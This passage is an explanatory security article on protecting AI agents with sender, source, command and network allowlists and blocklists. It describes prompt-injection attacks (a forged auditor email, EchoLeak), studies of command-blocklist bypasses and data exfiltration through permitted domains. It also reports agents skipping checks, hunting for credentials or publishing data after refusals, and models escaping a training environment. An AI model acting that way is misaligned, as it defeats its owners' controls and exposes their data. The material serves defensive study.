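Suppose Luis has approved only himself and Ana in a group of 20 people, and the bot stores the last 50 messages as background. If the other members wrote 40 of them, the model reads 40 messages from people who cannot start the bot. A member trying to influence the bot can post instructions and wait for Luis to mention it.

OpenClaw treats this as expected behaviour. If a report shows only that an unlisted person's text reaches the model, the developers count it as a suggestion for stricter settings, not a bypass. That is defensible as long as the stricter setting works, but on some platforms it did not. According to GitHub's *GHSA-QM77-8QJP-4VCM* (2026), OpenClaw did not apply the sender allowlist to the history of Slack threads before version 2026.4.2, so a stranger's messages could reach the model when an approved person replied in the same thread. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41376*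 describes a similar flaw in the adapter for Matrix, another chat system, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.31. GitHub rates the Slack flaw low severity, which seems fair because an attack works only if an approved person replies in the right thread and the model follows the stranger's instructions.

If the software compares permanent identifiers correctly, a sender allowlist guarantees that the message that starts the agent came from an approved account. It does not guarantee that approved people wrote the other texts the model reads while handling that message. It also does not guarantee that the sender wrote the whole message, since people forward and paste things, or that the agent will take only actions the sender wanted.

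### A stranger's email in the inbox

Luis asks his bot on Telegram to summarise his inbox and tell him what needs doing. Thirty emails have arrived overnight, including one from a stranger who poses as an auditor and asks for last month's invoices to be sent to an outside address.

The adapter compares Luis's account number with the list and admits his message. The model calls the tool for reading email, and the software returns the text of all thirty emails. The model will probably mention the auditor's request as one item in the summary. But because Luis asked what needs doing, the model may treat the request as one of the jobs and call the tool for sending email, with the invoices attached. The software then checks whether the person who started the agent may send email, and since that person is Luis, the email goes out.

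The stranger isn't on any list and never wrote to the bot. Setting "contextVisibility" to "allowlist" would not have helped, because OpenClaw applies it only to text that the chat platform supplies, and the emails came through a tool.

OpenClaw can limit tools for each sender, but its *Tool policy* warns that such a limit "does not authenticate other content in the model prompt". Still, if Ana had asked for the summary and her account could not send email, the software would have refused the call. Luis's own requests are the most dangerous to combine with a stranger's text because they carry the most authority.

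An owner can also connect Gmail so that each new email starts the agent automatically. Anyone who knows the address can then start it, much as if the owner had put a wildcard in the sender list. OpenClaw gives each email its own session to keep it separate from other conversations, but the agent still has all its tools.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority in this way long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory.

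One user gave the billing file's name as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and Tymshare lost the billing information. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it.

Hardy considers having the compiler reject the name of the billing file, which would be a blocklist. He objects that the directory held other sensitive files and that somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. An allowlist of programs that may write to the directory would not have helped either, because the compiler needed to be on it.

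Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to keep them apart. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file without having one.

An assistant reading Luis's inbox is a deputy too. It has Luis's authority over his email account, and a stranger's text can influence how it uses that authority. Hardy's solution only partly applies, though. The compiler's code could distinguish the file name the user supplied from the one built into the program. A language model receives Luis's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, so nobody can reliably trace a tool call back to the sentence that caused it.

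Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew on Hardy's idea in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, and programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. The centre argues that a model has no such separation to enforce, and that training it to prefer instructions, or marking which text is data, is an attempt to add one. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead, which fits the advice of OpenClaw's developers to assume that someone can manipulate the model.

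### EchoLeak

A company's assistant can check every sender correctly and still be open to attack by outsiders. Only employees can use Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers their questions by searching their emails, files and chats and giving the relevant ones to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

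*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the attack. The outsider's email covered several ordinary office topics, which made Copilot's search more likely to retrieve it. When the employee later asked about one of them, the model received the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led the model to put sensitive information into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send it out automatically. The software sent the data through a Microsoft service on Copilot's list of permitted destinations. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

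According to Ravia, no setting available to the company's administrators could have prevented the attack. Ravia compares the attack to an ordinary program that reaches protected files through a more privileged one, the problem Hardy called the confused deputy.

According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, disclosed it on June 11, and told Aim Labs that it had affected no customers. The flaw's entry in a public catalogue, Microsoft's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made three days after the disclosure. CISA also recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

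EchoLeak therefore shows that such an attack was possible, but not that criminals were using it. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, and current models resist injected instructions much better. But Microsoft has since fixed at least one more flaw of this kind, *CVE-2026-42824*, which it describes in nearly the same words, as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot.

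### Filters as blocklists of language

Microsoft had a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise prompt injection, that was supposed to stop emails like this one. It let the email through because the instructions read as if they were meant for the employee, with no mention of an AI anywhere in the email. Ravia adds that good examples for training such classifiers are scarce, because people can phrase the same instruction in so many ways and languages.

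A filter of this kind is a blocklist of language. Whether its entries are phrases or patterns that a model learned from examples, it lets through everything it doesn't recognise as bad. Harmful wording is even harder to list than malicious accounts, because an attacker whose account is blocked has to pay about a dollar for another WhatsApp number but can reword an email almost for free.

A blocklist can't cover every way to ask for an invoice, but it can work when there are few strings to block. Language models use special markers to show where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins, and a web page might include those markers to make its text look like the owner's. OpenClaw removes the known markers of several model families from outside text. Each family has only a few, so the list can be nearly complete, although somebody has to extend it when a new family appears.

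Google ran into both weaknesses of phrase lists in a study of injected instructions on public web pages, published in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for well-known phrases. Its Gemini model then judged whether the text looked out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, many of them articles and research papers about prompt injection. Google also acknowledges that the search may have missed unusual wording.

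Many of the real instructions were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or requests that AI agents stay away. A few tried to steal data, and some told the reader's assistant to delete all the files on the machine, though Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so this could be a rise from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it corrected for differences in size between snapshots of the archive. The increase is a reason to expect more attempts, but we can't infer much from it about how often an assistant meets one. The study also left out emails and most social media, where someone could target a particular person.

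Google found mostly individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting. The security company Forcepoint, which published a report around the same time, found signs of more organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes Forcepoint's researchers as saying that several sites shared the same templates, which suggested common tools. Neither team found sophisticated coordinated campaigns.

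Filters should catch much of this crude material, but they do badly against people who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all twelve published defences they tested, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Four of the twelve were filters, and attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts didn't look harmful or openly contradict the user, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of legitimate text.

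The researchers' attack program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, but somebody emailing a stranger's assistant does not. Their results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for Luis's inbox. However, an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it.

Even a filter that nobody tries to defeat will produce many false alarms if hostile emails are rare. Suppose one email in 1,000 is hostile, and the filter catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 emails, it would catch nine of the ten hostile ones and flag about 100 harmless ones, so about 11 in 12 alarms would be false. An owner who gets used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real one. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attacks.

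### Reading only listed sources

The alternative is to let the model read text only from sources on an allowlist. In a comment on EchoLeak, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) blames such thefts on a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A source allowlist aims to remove the exposure, whatever wording the attacker chooses.

For Luis's inbox, the software would pass on only emails from addresses he has listed. It would first check that they really came from those addresses, since anyone can type a false one into the "From" line. If 12 of the 30 emails qualify, the auditor's email never reaches the model. Neither do the other 17, which might include a customer's first enquiry, a hospital appointment and a notice that his flight has been rescheduled. Luis most needs summaries of emails like these because he wasn't expecting them.

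Companies face the same trade-off. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak reportedly included options to keep external communications out of Copilot in some contexts, and that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. If a sales department used these options for everything, its assistant could not read what customers write. A team that works mainly with internal documents might hardly notice the restriction.

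Luis can recover some of what he loses without letting strangers' text reach the model. Ordinary code can add a count of the emails from unlisted senders to the summary, 18 in this case, and show him their subject lines to read himself. He can then forward the hospital's letter to the bot. This leaves him to spot the attacks, and he will catch the false auditor more often than he will catch a line hidden in white letters on a PDF.

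A source allowlist also depends on Luis knowing who can write to each source. Ana is on his list, but she may forward a chain letter. A website he trusts may have a comment section. The operators of OpenClaw's public registry of skills, which are add-on instructions for the agent, do not write most of the skills in it. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one that offered stock prices and told users they had to install a program first. The program was malicious, and the skill never fetched any prices. Once an owner installs a skill, OpenClaw gives its text to the model with the same authority as the owner's instructions.

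Some text that reaches the model has no obvious source to put on an allowlist. Suwansathit and colleagues found four advisories in which OpenClaw put outside text into the model's context through routes nobody had thought of as carrying instructions. The routes were information about a Slack channel, headers from an error log, the names of linked resources and parts of file paths. A model may act on a folder's name, which ordinary software treats only as a label. A strict source allowlist therefore has to cover every route into the prompt, and developers have to find them all first.

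For sources that an owner cannot list, OpenClaw recommends a separate reader agent without tools. This agent reads the strangers' emails and passes a summary to the main agent. The reader agent can't send the invoices, but a stranger's text still influences its summary, and the main agent may act on it. The separation can also fail because OpenClaw lets agents message each other by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair. The owner has to list the permitted pairs or turn the feature off.

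The owner can narrow this gap with ordinary code that accepts nothing from the reader except the email's number and a fixed label, such as "bill", "appointment", "customer" or "other". The auditor's email could still lead the reader to choose the wrong label, but its request for invoices would not reach an agent that can send them. Luis would see an unfamiliar sender under "bill" and have to open the email himself.

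## Lists of forbidden commands

A stranger's email that misleads Luis's agent does no harm until the agent acts on it. If the agent has a command line, checking its commands is one of the last chances to prevent that harm. Many owners write this check as a blocklist, because they can easily think of commands they fear and don't want to approve all the others.

The software has to decide whether to block a command before it runs, based only on its text, but the owner cares about what the command does to the computer. Luis may forbid the usual command for deleting files because he is afraid of losing his photos. But that rule covers only one of the many programs on his computer that can delete a file, some of which were written for other jobs.

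System administrators had this problem long before AI agents. Sudo, a standard Unix tool, lets an administrator give a user extra powers for certain commands, or for all commands except a few. Its developers warn in the manual that excluding commands this way "rarely works as intended".

### Text and effect

Chen and Lin (2026) define this difference exactly in *One Goal, Many Commands*. A deny-rule is a yes-or-no test of a command's text, which consists of the program's name and the words after it, such as a file name. A blocklist refuses a command if any of its rules matches. An operation is a change in the machine's state, such as a file disappearing or its contents appearing on the screen. Two commands perform the same operation if they leave the machine in the same state, even if they work differently.

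A list of forbidden commands fully blocks an operation only if it includes every command on the machine that can perform it. If it includes only some of them, the block is partial. A bypass is a command that can perform the operation but isn't on the list. It doesn't have to exploit a flaw, and can be a program working as its developers intended.

Chen and Lin describe a real project that uses Claude Code and has a blocklist of six rules. Each rule forbids using one common program for displaying or searching text on files whose names contain ".env". The list's purpose is clear to programmers, who often keep passwords and access keys in such files. But other ordinary programs on the same machine can also print these files, and no rule matches if the agent proposes one of them.

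### What 1,709 lists left open

Chen and Lin looked for such gaps in blocklists that programmers had published on GitHub with their projects. The lists were for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode, an open-source programming agent. They found 24,453 projects with lists for Claude Code and took a random sample of 1,000. Adding the lists for the other two agents brought the total to 1,709 lists with 13,332 rules, or about eight per list.

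They studied seven operations on files: printing, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing access permissions, and changing the owner or group. For each program on a standard Debian Linux system, they gave a language model the program's documentation and asked which of the seven operations the program could perform by itself, and with what arguments. They then tested each proposal in a sandbox. To find out whether a program could print a file, for example, the test software put a random marker in a file, ran the command and checked whether the marker appeared in the output. If a proposal failed, the model received the error message and could try up to five times to correct the command.

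Chen and Lin applied the same procedure to the commands that each list refused and identified the operations that the list blocked at least in part. They counted any other program that could perform one of these operations as a bypass. Every bypass had to work in the sandbox, so invented commands could not inflate the count, but the model may have missed some bypasses.

Of the lists that blocked a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% missed at least one bypass, depending on the operation. The rate stayed above 46% for each of the three agents and above 44% for both obscure and popular projects. Projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from such projects, so the difference may be due to chance.

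Chen and Lin also counted how many commands the author of an incomplete list would have to add to block each operation fully:

| Operation | Average | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a file | 217 | 200 | 222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63 | 180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5 | 106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27 | 40 |
| Change the owner or group | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| Change the access permissions | 3 | 1 | 13 |

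For printing, the incomplete lists missed between 200 and 222 programs, so even the best blocked only about a tenth of the routes. That may help against accidents, since an agent probably tries common programs first, and teaching material from UT Austin describes rules of this kind as guardrails against accidents. Someone looking for a way around the list needs only one program, so the difference between the best and worst lists would hardly matter to them.

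The operation in the last row, changing access permissions, is easier to block. Few programs do it, so an author needs only about three more entries. A blocklist for the markers that separate speakers in a model's input also has few things to cover.

To fully block every operation that a list tries to block, its author would have to add 180 commands on average and 603 in the worst case. This average is lower than the average for printing alone, presumably because many lists don't try to block printing. The author would also have to review the list whenever someone installs a new program, because new programs add to R but not to B.

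Finding gaps in these lists takes little time or money. Chen and Lin's evaluation covered every list in three hours and cost $25 in model use, while an attacker needs only one bypass for one list. The agent that proposes the command is also a language model, and it can produce many commands that the list's author has never heard of.

### Why authors miss so many commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. The first is that authors don't know the commands exist. They used Debian's popularity ranking to estimate how well known each command is, and found that less popular commands were more likely to be bypasses, except for deletion, where popularity made practically no difference.

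The second explanation is that programmers leave some commands off on purpose because they also have legitimate uses. Forbidding a command because it can overwrite a file, for example, blocks its other uses too. Commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin take this as confirmation, but the evidence is weaker than for the first cause. A command that can do three things has more chances to be a bypass than a command that can do one, even if every programmer forgot about both. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require asking the programmers.

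Chen and Lin rejected the third explanation, that a program's apparent purpose hides its ability to do harm. They checked a public collection of short summaries that volunteers write for common commands. Among commands whose summary mentioned an operation, 40.1% were bypasses for it, compared with 5.7% of the others. The comparison is not quite conclusive, because most of the others cannot perform the operation at all. It still shows that someone writing a blocklist could find many of the missing commands by reading these summaries, but very few people will read hundreds of them to protect one file.

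If versatile programs are part of the problem, a complete list takes time to write and also interferes with legitimate work. A programming agent needs to read, write and copy files all day, and blocking all 217 commands for printing would remove many of the tools it uses.

### How much the numbers prove

The percentages depend on how Chen and Lin inferred what each list's author wanted to block. They assumed that anyone who forbids a command means to block every file operation it can perform. But a programmer might forbid a whole programming language only because the project doesn't use it. Their method would assume that the programmer wanted to block every file operation a program in that language can carry out, so the list would almost certainly count as a failure. This probably pushes the percentages up, while the bypasses that the model overlooked push them down. The counts in the table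 are less open to this objection, because they depend mainly on what the programs can do.

The study covers only file operations on one standard Linux system. Chen and Lin did not test network operations, such as sending a password to an outside server, because that would have required simulated servers. A real programmer's computer usually has more software than their test system, and so more ways to do what a blocklist forbids.

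They also assume an attacker who can choose the command the agent proposes and who knows the list. The second assumption is realistic, since Chen and Lin could download all 1,709 lists. The first is much stronger, because current models ignore most injected instructions. The results therefore show how well a blocklist works after the model has been misled, but they don't measure how often that happens.

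A command that gets past a blocklist may still not run, because most agents ask the user before running a command that no list covers. Chen and Lin think this helps little, since users accept 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But a user who reads the request can still refuse it, so the harm from a gap in the blocklist depends on how the agent treats unlisted commands by default. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that OpenCode by default allows commands inside the project folder and comes with no list of dangerous ones. Unless the user changes that default, their own blocklist is nearly the only protection. A newer version of OpenCode's permission system refuses by default.

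### One list over five weeks

Roy (2026) describes maintaining such a list in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*. At the University of Iowa, Roy uses a coding agent to edit and build a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files can contain unpublished research, or methods that the group has licensed and may not share. The compiler has to read these files, but Roy did not want the agent to, because whatever the agent reads leaves the machine.

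The blocklist started with 14 rules and grew to 488, 540, 556 and finally 586 over four revisions, although it protected the same directory and the same file throughout. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names, and the last added none.

Despite these shrinking numbers, Roy's finished list was probably incomplete. It named 145 commands, while Chen and Lin's Debian system had over 200 that could print a file, though the two machines may differ. Roy made the last revision because fifteen commands that the list forbade for the directory were still allowed for the single file. Each rule names one command and one target, so the rules could not express that both locations should have the same protection. Roy adds that nobody can check a list of this length by reading it.

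Roy then considered fifteen ways in which the protected text could reach the agent. The permission rules, which include the blocklist, covered three of them. The sandbox, which can refuse access to a file whatever the command looks like, covered seven more. Neither covered the other five. Roy tested only two of the fifteen and classified the rest from documentation and reasoning, and nobody else checked the classification.

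The compiler is the hardest of the five. It needs access to the files, and the agent can start it and read what it prints, so it is a confused deputy like the compiler in Hardy's story. Rules about a command's text or a file's location cannot prevent this, because neither kind specifies which program will use what it reads. Roy has accepted this gap and tells others with similar arrangements to assume that the compiler's output can leak protected material.

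Text rules also block harmless commands. Over seven weeks, the software refused 64 of the agent's requests. In 54 of these, the agent had chained several commands together and only one broke a rule, but the software refused the whole chain.

### What replaced the lists

Companies that make coding agents have moved away from text-based blocklists. In 2025, the AI code editor Cursor replaced its blocklist for automatically run commands with an allowlist after researchers found ways around it, according to The Hacker News (2025). Claude Code had a blocklist of dangerous options for otherwise harmless commands, which Anthropic also replaced with an allowlist, according to *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026).

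GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), the advisory for the Claude Code flaw, notes that an attacker could exploit it reliably only by getting text into the model's context. The harmless commands were already on an allowlist, which shows that an allowlist of programs can contain a blocklist of the options it refuses for each program. The allowlist then protects only as well as that blocklist.

Google has deprecated the setting for forbidden commands in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* directs users to policy rules instead. These rules can still match a command by its opening words, so a user can use them to recreate the old blocklist.

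Claude Code still uses one blocklist of this kind. In its "auto mode", a second model, rather than the user, reviews risky commands. Some users have already allowed certain commands to run without asking, including commands that can execute any code. When auto mode starts, the program uses a list to find the permissions for such commands and suspends them, so that the second model reviews the commands. Chen and Lin found that this list omitted a program that comes with every common version of Linux, and they reported the omission to Anthropic. The company acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

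The reviewing model has instructions to judge a command by its real effect, not its wording. Cursor has a similar reviewer, and users can give it rules in plain English. Cursor's *Run Modes* gives the example of requiring approval before any command that modifies a certain kind of resource. A rule like this can cover commands its author has never heard of. But it depends on a model's judgement, and Cursor warns that the reviewer will sometimes allow a call that the user would have blocked.

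A sandbox can enforce a rule where the effect happens. If the operating system blocks access to the secrets file for every program the agent starts, it doesn't matter which of the 200 or so programs the agent tries. This works well when no program in the sandbox needs the file, but it doesn't work for Roy, whose compiler needs it.

### Agents that try another way

A blocklist can fail even when nobody is attacking. Before Cursor withdrew its list, a user complained on the company's forum, in a post titled *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, that the agent had started a program the user had forbidden. The user had listed the program because it was a nuisance, and the post doesn't mention an attacker. The list didn't match the command because the agent had worded it slightly differently.

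Anthropic has seen its own agents look for a way around whatever stops them. In one case from its internal records, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the reviewing model blocked the attempt.

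None of these agents was following an attacker's instructions. Anthropic calls the behaviour overeager because the agent, in trying to finish the user's task, goes further than the user would approve. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) treats switching to a second method after a refusal as the characteristic sign of an agent working around a protected file. The paper separates agents that had read the rule from agents that saw only "Permission denied". The second group may have mistaken the refusal for a technical fault, which an agent would normally be right to work around.

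Software can therefore reduce the problem by giving a reason for each refusal. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user. Airlock Digital's software, which controls what may run on company computers, also returns its decision to the agent and lets administrators suggest an alternative. The company's product chief, David Cottingham, argues in Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* that agents "don't simply stop when an action is blocked". He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the cases from Anthropic support it.

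A limit on attempts doesn't make up for an incomplete list. Suppose a list blocks 90% of the commands that would achieve some goal, and the agent picks one of those commands at random for each attempt. The chance that the list blocks three attempts is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the agent gets through within three attempts about 27% of the time. With ten attempts, it gets through about 65% of the time.

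Real agents probably start with familiar commands rather than picking at random. The list is most likely to cover those, so the first few attempts should fail more often than this. But after each refusal, the agent moves on to less common commands, which are the ones Chen and Lin found missing. If the default is to refuse, the rarer commands fail too, unless one of the permitted programs can do the forbidden job. Cursor warns that a determined agent might get past its allowlist as well.

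## Lists of permitted commands, tools and destinations

An allowlist refuses any program not on it, including those that a blocklist's author would have forgotten to ban. Its weak point is the entries it does have. An owner approves the name of a program, website or tool with a particular job in mind, but the software permits everything that can be done under that name.

Suppose Luis lets a programming agent edit the files in one project and run that project's tests without asking. Running the tests executes the code in the test files, which the agent can edit. His two allowlist entries therefore permit any program the agent can write, including one that deletes his photos. NVIDIA warns of this risk with test commands and with commands that install software packages. Programmers routinely permit both, but if an attacker can influence the input the agent gives these commands, permitting them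 is equivalent to letting the agent run anything.

### Judging a command by its text

Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories, 77 concerned the software that decides which commands may run. Suwansathit and colleagues trace these 77 to a single assumption, that a program can identify a command by reading its text. Three flaws that the developers fixed between February 22 and 24, 2026 violated this assumption in unrelated ways.

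OpenClaw checks each command against the allowlist before the shell, the program that interprets command lines, runs it. If the check and the shell interpret the same text differently, the check approves one command and the shell runs another. This happened with text that continued from one line to the next. The check missed a second command inside the approved one, and the shell ran both.

Another flaw involved programs that bundle dozens of tools in a single file and choose between them by the next word in the command. When an owner permanently approved such a command, OpenClaw recorded only the name of the bundle, so approving one script could also approve every later command run through the same bundle. For some programs that only start other programs, OpenClaw already identified the program being started, but its list of these did not include bundles. The developers had to write a new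 component to handle them.

The remaining flaw was in the rules for options, the extra words that change what a program does. OpenClaw treated some programs as safe as long as a command avoided certain options, but it checked only for their exact spellings. The programs also accepted shortened spellings, which the check let through. As in Claude Code, an allowlist of programs contained a blocklist of options, and the blocklist was incomplete. OpenClaw now expands shortened options before checking them and refuses any it cannot identify.

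Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the check should interpret a command as the shell will and refuse whatever it cannot interpret. They say a longer list of forbidden items would not solve the problem. Their simpler alternative is to start approved programs directly with their arguments, without the shell, so that nothing interprets the text a second time.

Cursor's allowlist had a similar flaw. By default, the editor asked users to approve every command, but they could replace this stricter rule with an allowlist. *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that an attacker who misled the model could run unlisted commands without the approval of users who had made this switch. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.

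Reading a command correctly isn't enough if the list permits too much. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands it considers safe to run without confirmation. *CVE-2025-55284*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes this list as "overly broad" in versions before 1.0.4. An agent that had taken in hostile text could read a file and then send its contents over the network without asking the user for permission. GitHub rated the flaw as high severity. Reading files and contacting servers are both routine for a programming agent, which may be why nobody objected to the entries earlier. A reviewer who examines entries one at a time can miss what two of them allow in combination.

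### Limits set by the operating system

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why a check inside the agent's software has a limited reach. The software can check a command before it starts, but it can't monitor or control the programs that the command launches, directly or indirectly. The operating system can, because every program has to go through it to open a file or a network connection. Its rules would therefore also cover a deletion hidden in one of Luis's test files.

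The company's security testers consider three such limits mandatory: no connections to arbitrary sites, no writing to files outside the project, and no writing to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. Some configuration files contain commands that run automatically outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit one can run its own commands there. The testers suggest refusing everything else by default and having a person approve each exception, and they warn against letting one approval cover later attempts. They expect these limits to make lists of commands largely redundant, though still useful if the sandbox is set up wrongly.

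In OpenClaw, 39 advisories concerned the sandbox, two of them critical. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw had passed its sandbox settings to Docker, the software that runs the sandbox, without checking them. Someone who could influence the settings, for instance through a malicious plugin, could give the program inside the sandbox control over Docker itself and so let it escape. The repair added 691 lines of code and removed six, which indicates that there had been little checking before.

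The file that stores an allowlist also needs protection. In another OpenClaw flaw, anyone who could send commands through the gateway could also change the list of approved commands. Combined with a flaw that leaked the gateway's access token, this could let an attacker run anything on the owner's machine. Each flaw was rated only moderate or high severity, but the combination worked because no single check covered the whole attack. As part of the fix, the developers made the approval list unreachable through such commands.

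Limits on files don't help when a program the agent uses needs the protected files, as Roy's compiler did. Rules about network destinations reduce the harm in such cases, because data the agent has read still has to leave the machine.

### Permitted destinations as a way out

Under default-deny egress, as in NVIDIA's NemoClaw sandbox, an agent can reach only listed destinations, and the list can be very short. In an example from *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), an agent on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can reach the service that looks up website addresses, a gateway to its tool servers, and its language model provider. The rules have to list hosts by name because their numerical addresses keep changing.

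*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, gives each type of agent its own list of permitted destinations. Research agents can reach their model provider, GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents can reach the model provider, Slack and Telegram. The system blocks and logs everything else. Somebody has to keep these lists up to date, and developers regularly need temporary exceptions for new destinations.

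Where companies had properly restricted outbound connections, NVIDIA's testers could not open a direct connection to the machine and had to work through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. But they could often still get passwords by leading the agent to reveal them in the chat, because a list of network destinations does not cover the agent's own replies.

Data can also leak through a permitted host, as with a Microsoft service in EchoLeak. GitHub and Telegram serve millions of accounts from the same addresses, so a rule that allows the owner's account also allows an attacker's. Even a request that only fetches a page can carry data in its web address. Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* that approving a host means trusting the platform, "not everything people can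 write on it".

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's files, shows how hard it is to choose a safe list. By default it could contact only certain domains, a limit meant to stop a misled assistant from sending files to an attacker. Willison (2026) describes how the security company PromptArmor got files out anyway by sending them to Anthropic's API domain, which was on the list. That entry is hard to remove because the assistant has to reach its model, and the short list in the Kubernetes example has a similar one. To prevent this, the software would also have to check whose account each request uses, which a list of domain names cannot specify.

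Some websites will fetch any other page on request and return its contents. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which AI agents coordinated through someone else's wiki. Their sandbox was supposed to limit the sites they could reach, but in 4,682 edits under 942 names, the agents recorded reaching other sites, almost always through permitted services of this kind. They didn't have to break the proxy that enforced the rules. An allowlist that includes such a service in effect permits every site the service can fetch.

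PromptArmor's *what domains should i add to my allowlist* (2026) therefore advises owners to check each domain for such routes before listing it. PromptArmor sells security for AI products, but its Cowork finding gives the advice some weight. Thakker thinks most lists fail because programmers who need to install packages add public registries, where anyone can publish. The remedy is an internal copy of the registry that holds only reviewed packages, which also removes one of the routes to running arbitrary code.

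Luis may also want an assistant that researches whatever he asks about, and he can't list in advance every site it will need. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) considers domain lists impractical for this kind of work. A user who approves a web search tool approves every address it might visit and any data those addresses might contain. Many programs shorten addresses on the screen, so the user wouldn't see data at the end of one. Thakker proposes letting a research agent read widely but keeping private information away from it, and giving an agent that handles customer records no unrestricted way to send data out.

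OpenAI has stopped using lists of permitted internet destinations when it trains its most capable models. It announced this in October 2026, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) restated in November that such training runs "with no live internet access". In July, some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company then limited its training systems' outside connections to a few services needed for measurement, logging and authentication, and had AI agents attack them. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found flaws in almost every one of these services, which gave them limited access to the internet.

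These were among the strongest models in existence, and they were looking for a way out. A personal assistant misled by a stranger's email is a much weaker opponent. Still, OpenAI's list was short, specialists had chosen its entries, and nearly all of them leaked. The company could do without live access because it built what Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* calls an "offline world", a stored collection of web pages for the agents to browse. Luis's assistant needs live access because it can't pay a bill through a stored copy of his bank's website.

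### Refunding the person who sent money last week

Tools raise the same problem, but an owner can do more about it because a tool call usually has a separate field for each detail. A payment tool, for instance, takes a recipient and an amount.

Suppose Luis writes, "Refund the person who sent me money last week." *Sapien*, a Google study by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses this request to show the limits of a list of tools. If a permanent list includes the payment tool, the tool is available even when Luis only wants a summary of his inbox. If the list omits it, refunds are impossible. A list written for each request is better. For the summary it would leave out payments, and for the refund it would contain two tools, one that lists transactions and one that sends money.

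But the second list still permits far too much. If text hidden in a transaction's description misleads the agent, the agent can send any amount to any account, because the list restricts neither. Luis could not have put the right recipient and amount in the list at the start, since he left it to the agent to look them up.

Sapien solves this with a policy that refers to results the agent does not have yet. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads only Luis's request and the tool documentation. It then writes rules for the order in which tools may be called and what the calls may contain. Here the agent must list the transactions first. It may then send money only to someone who appears as a sender in the past week's transactions, and only an amount that appears there.

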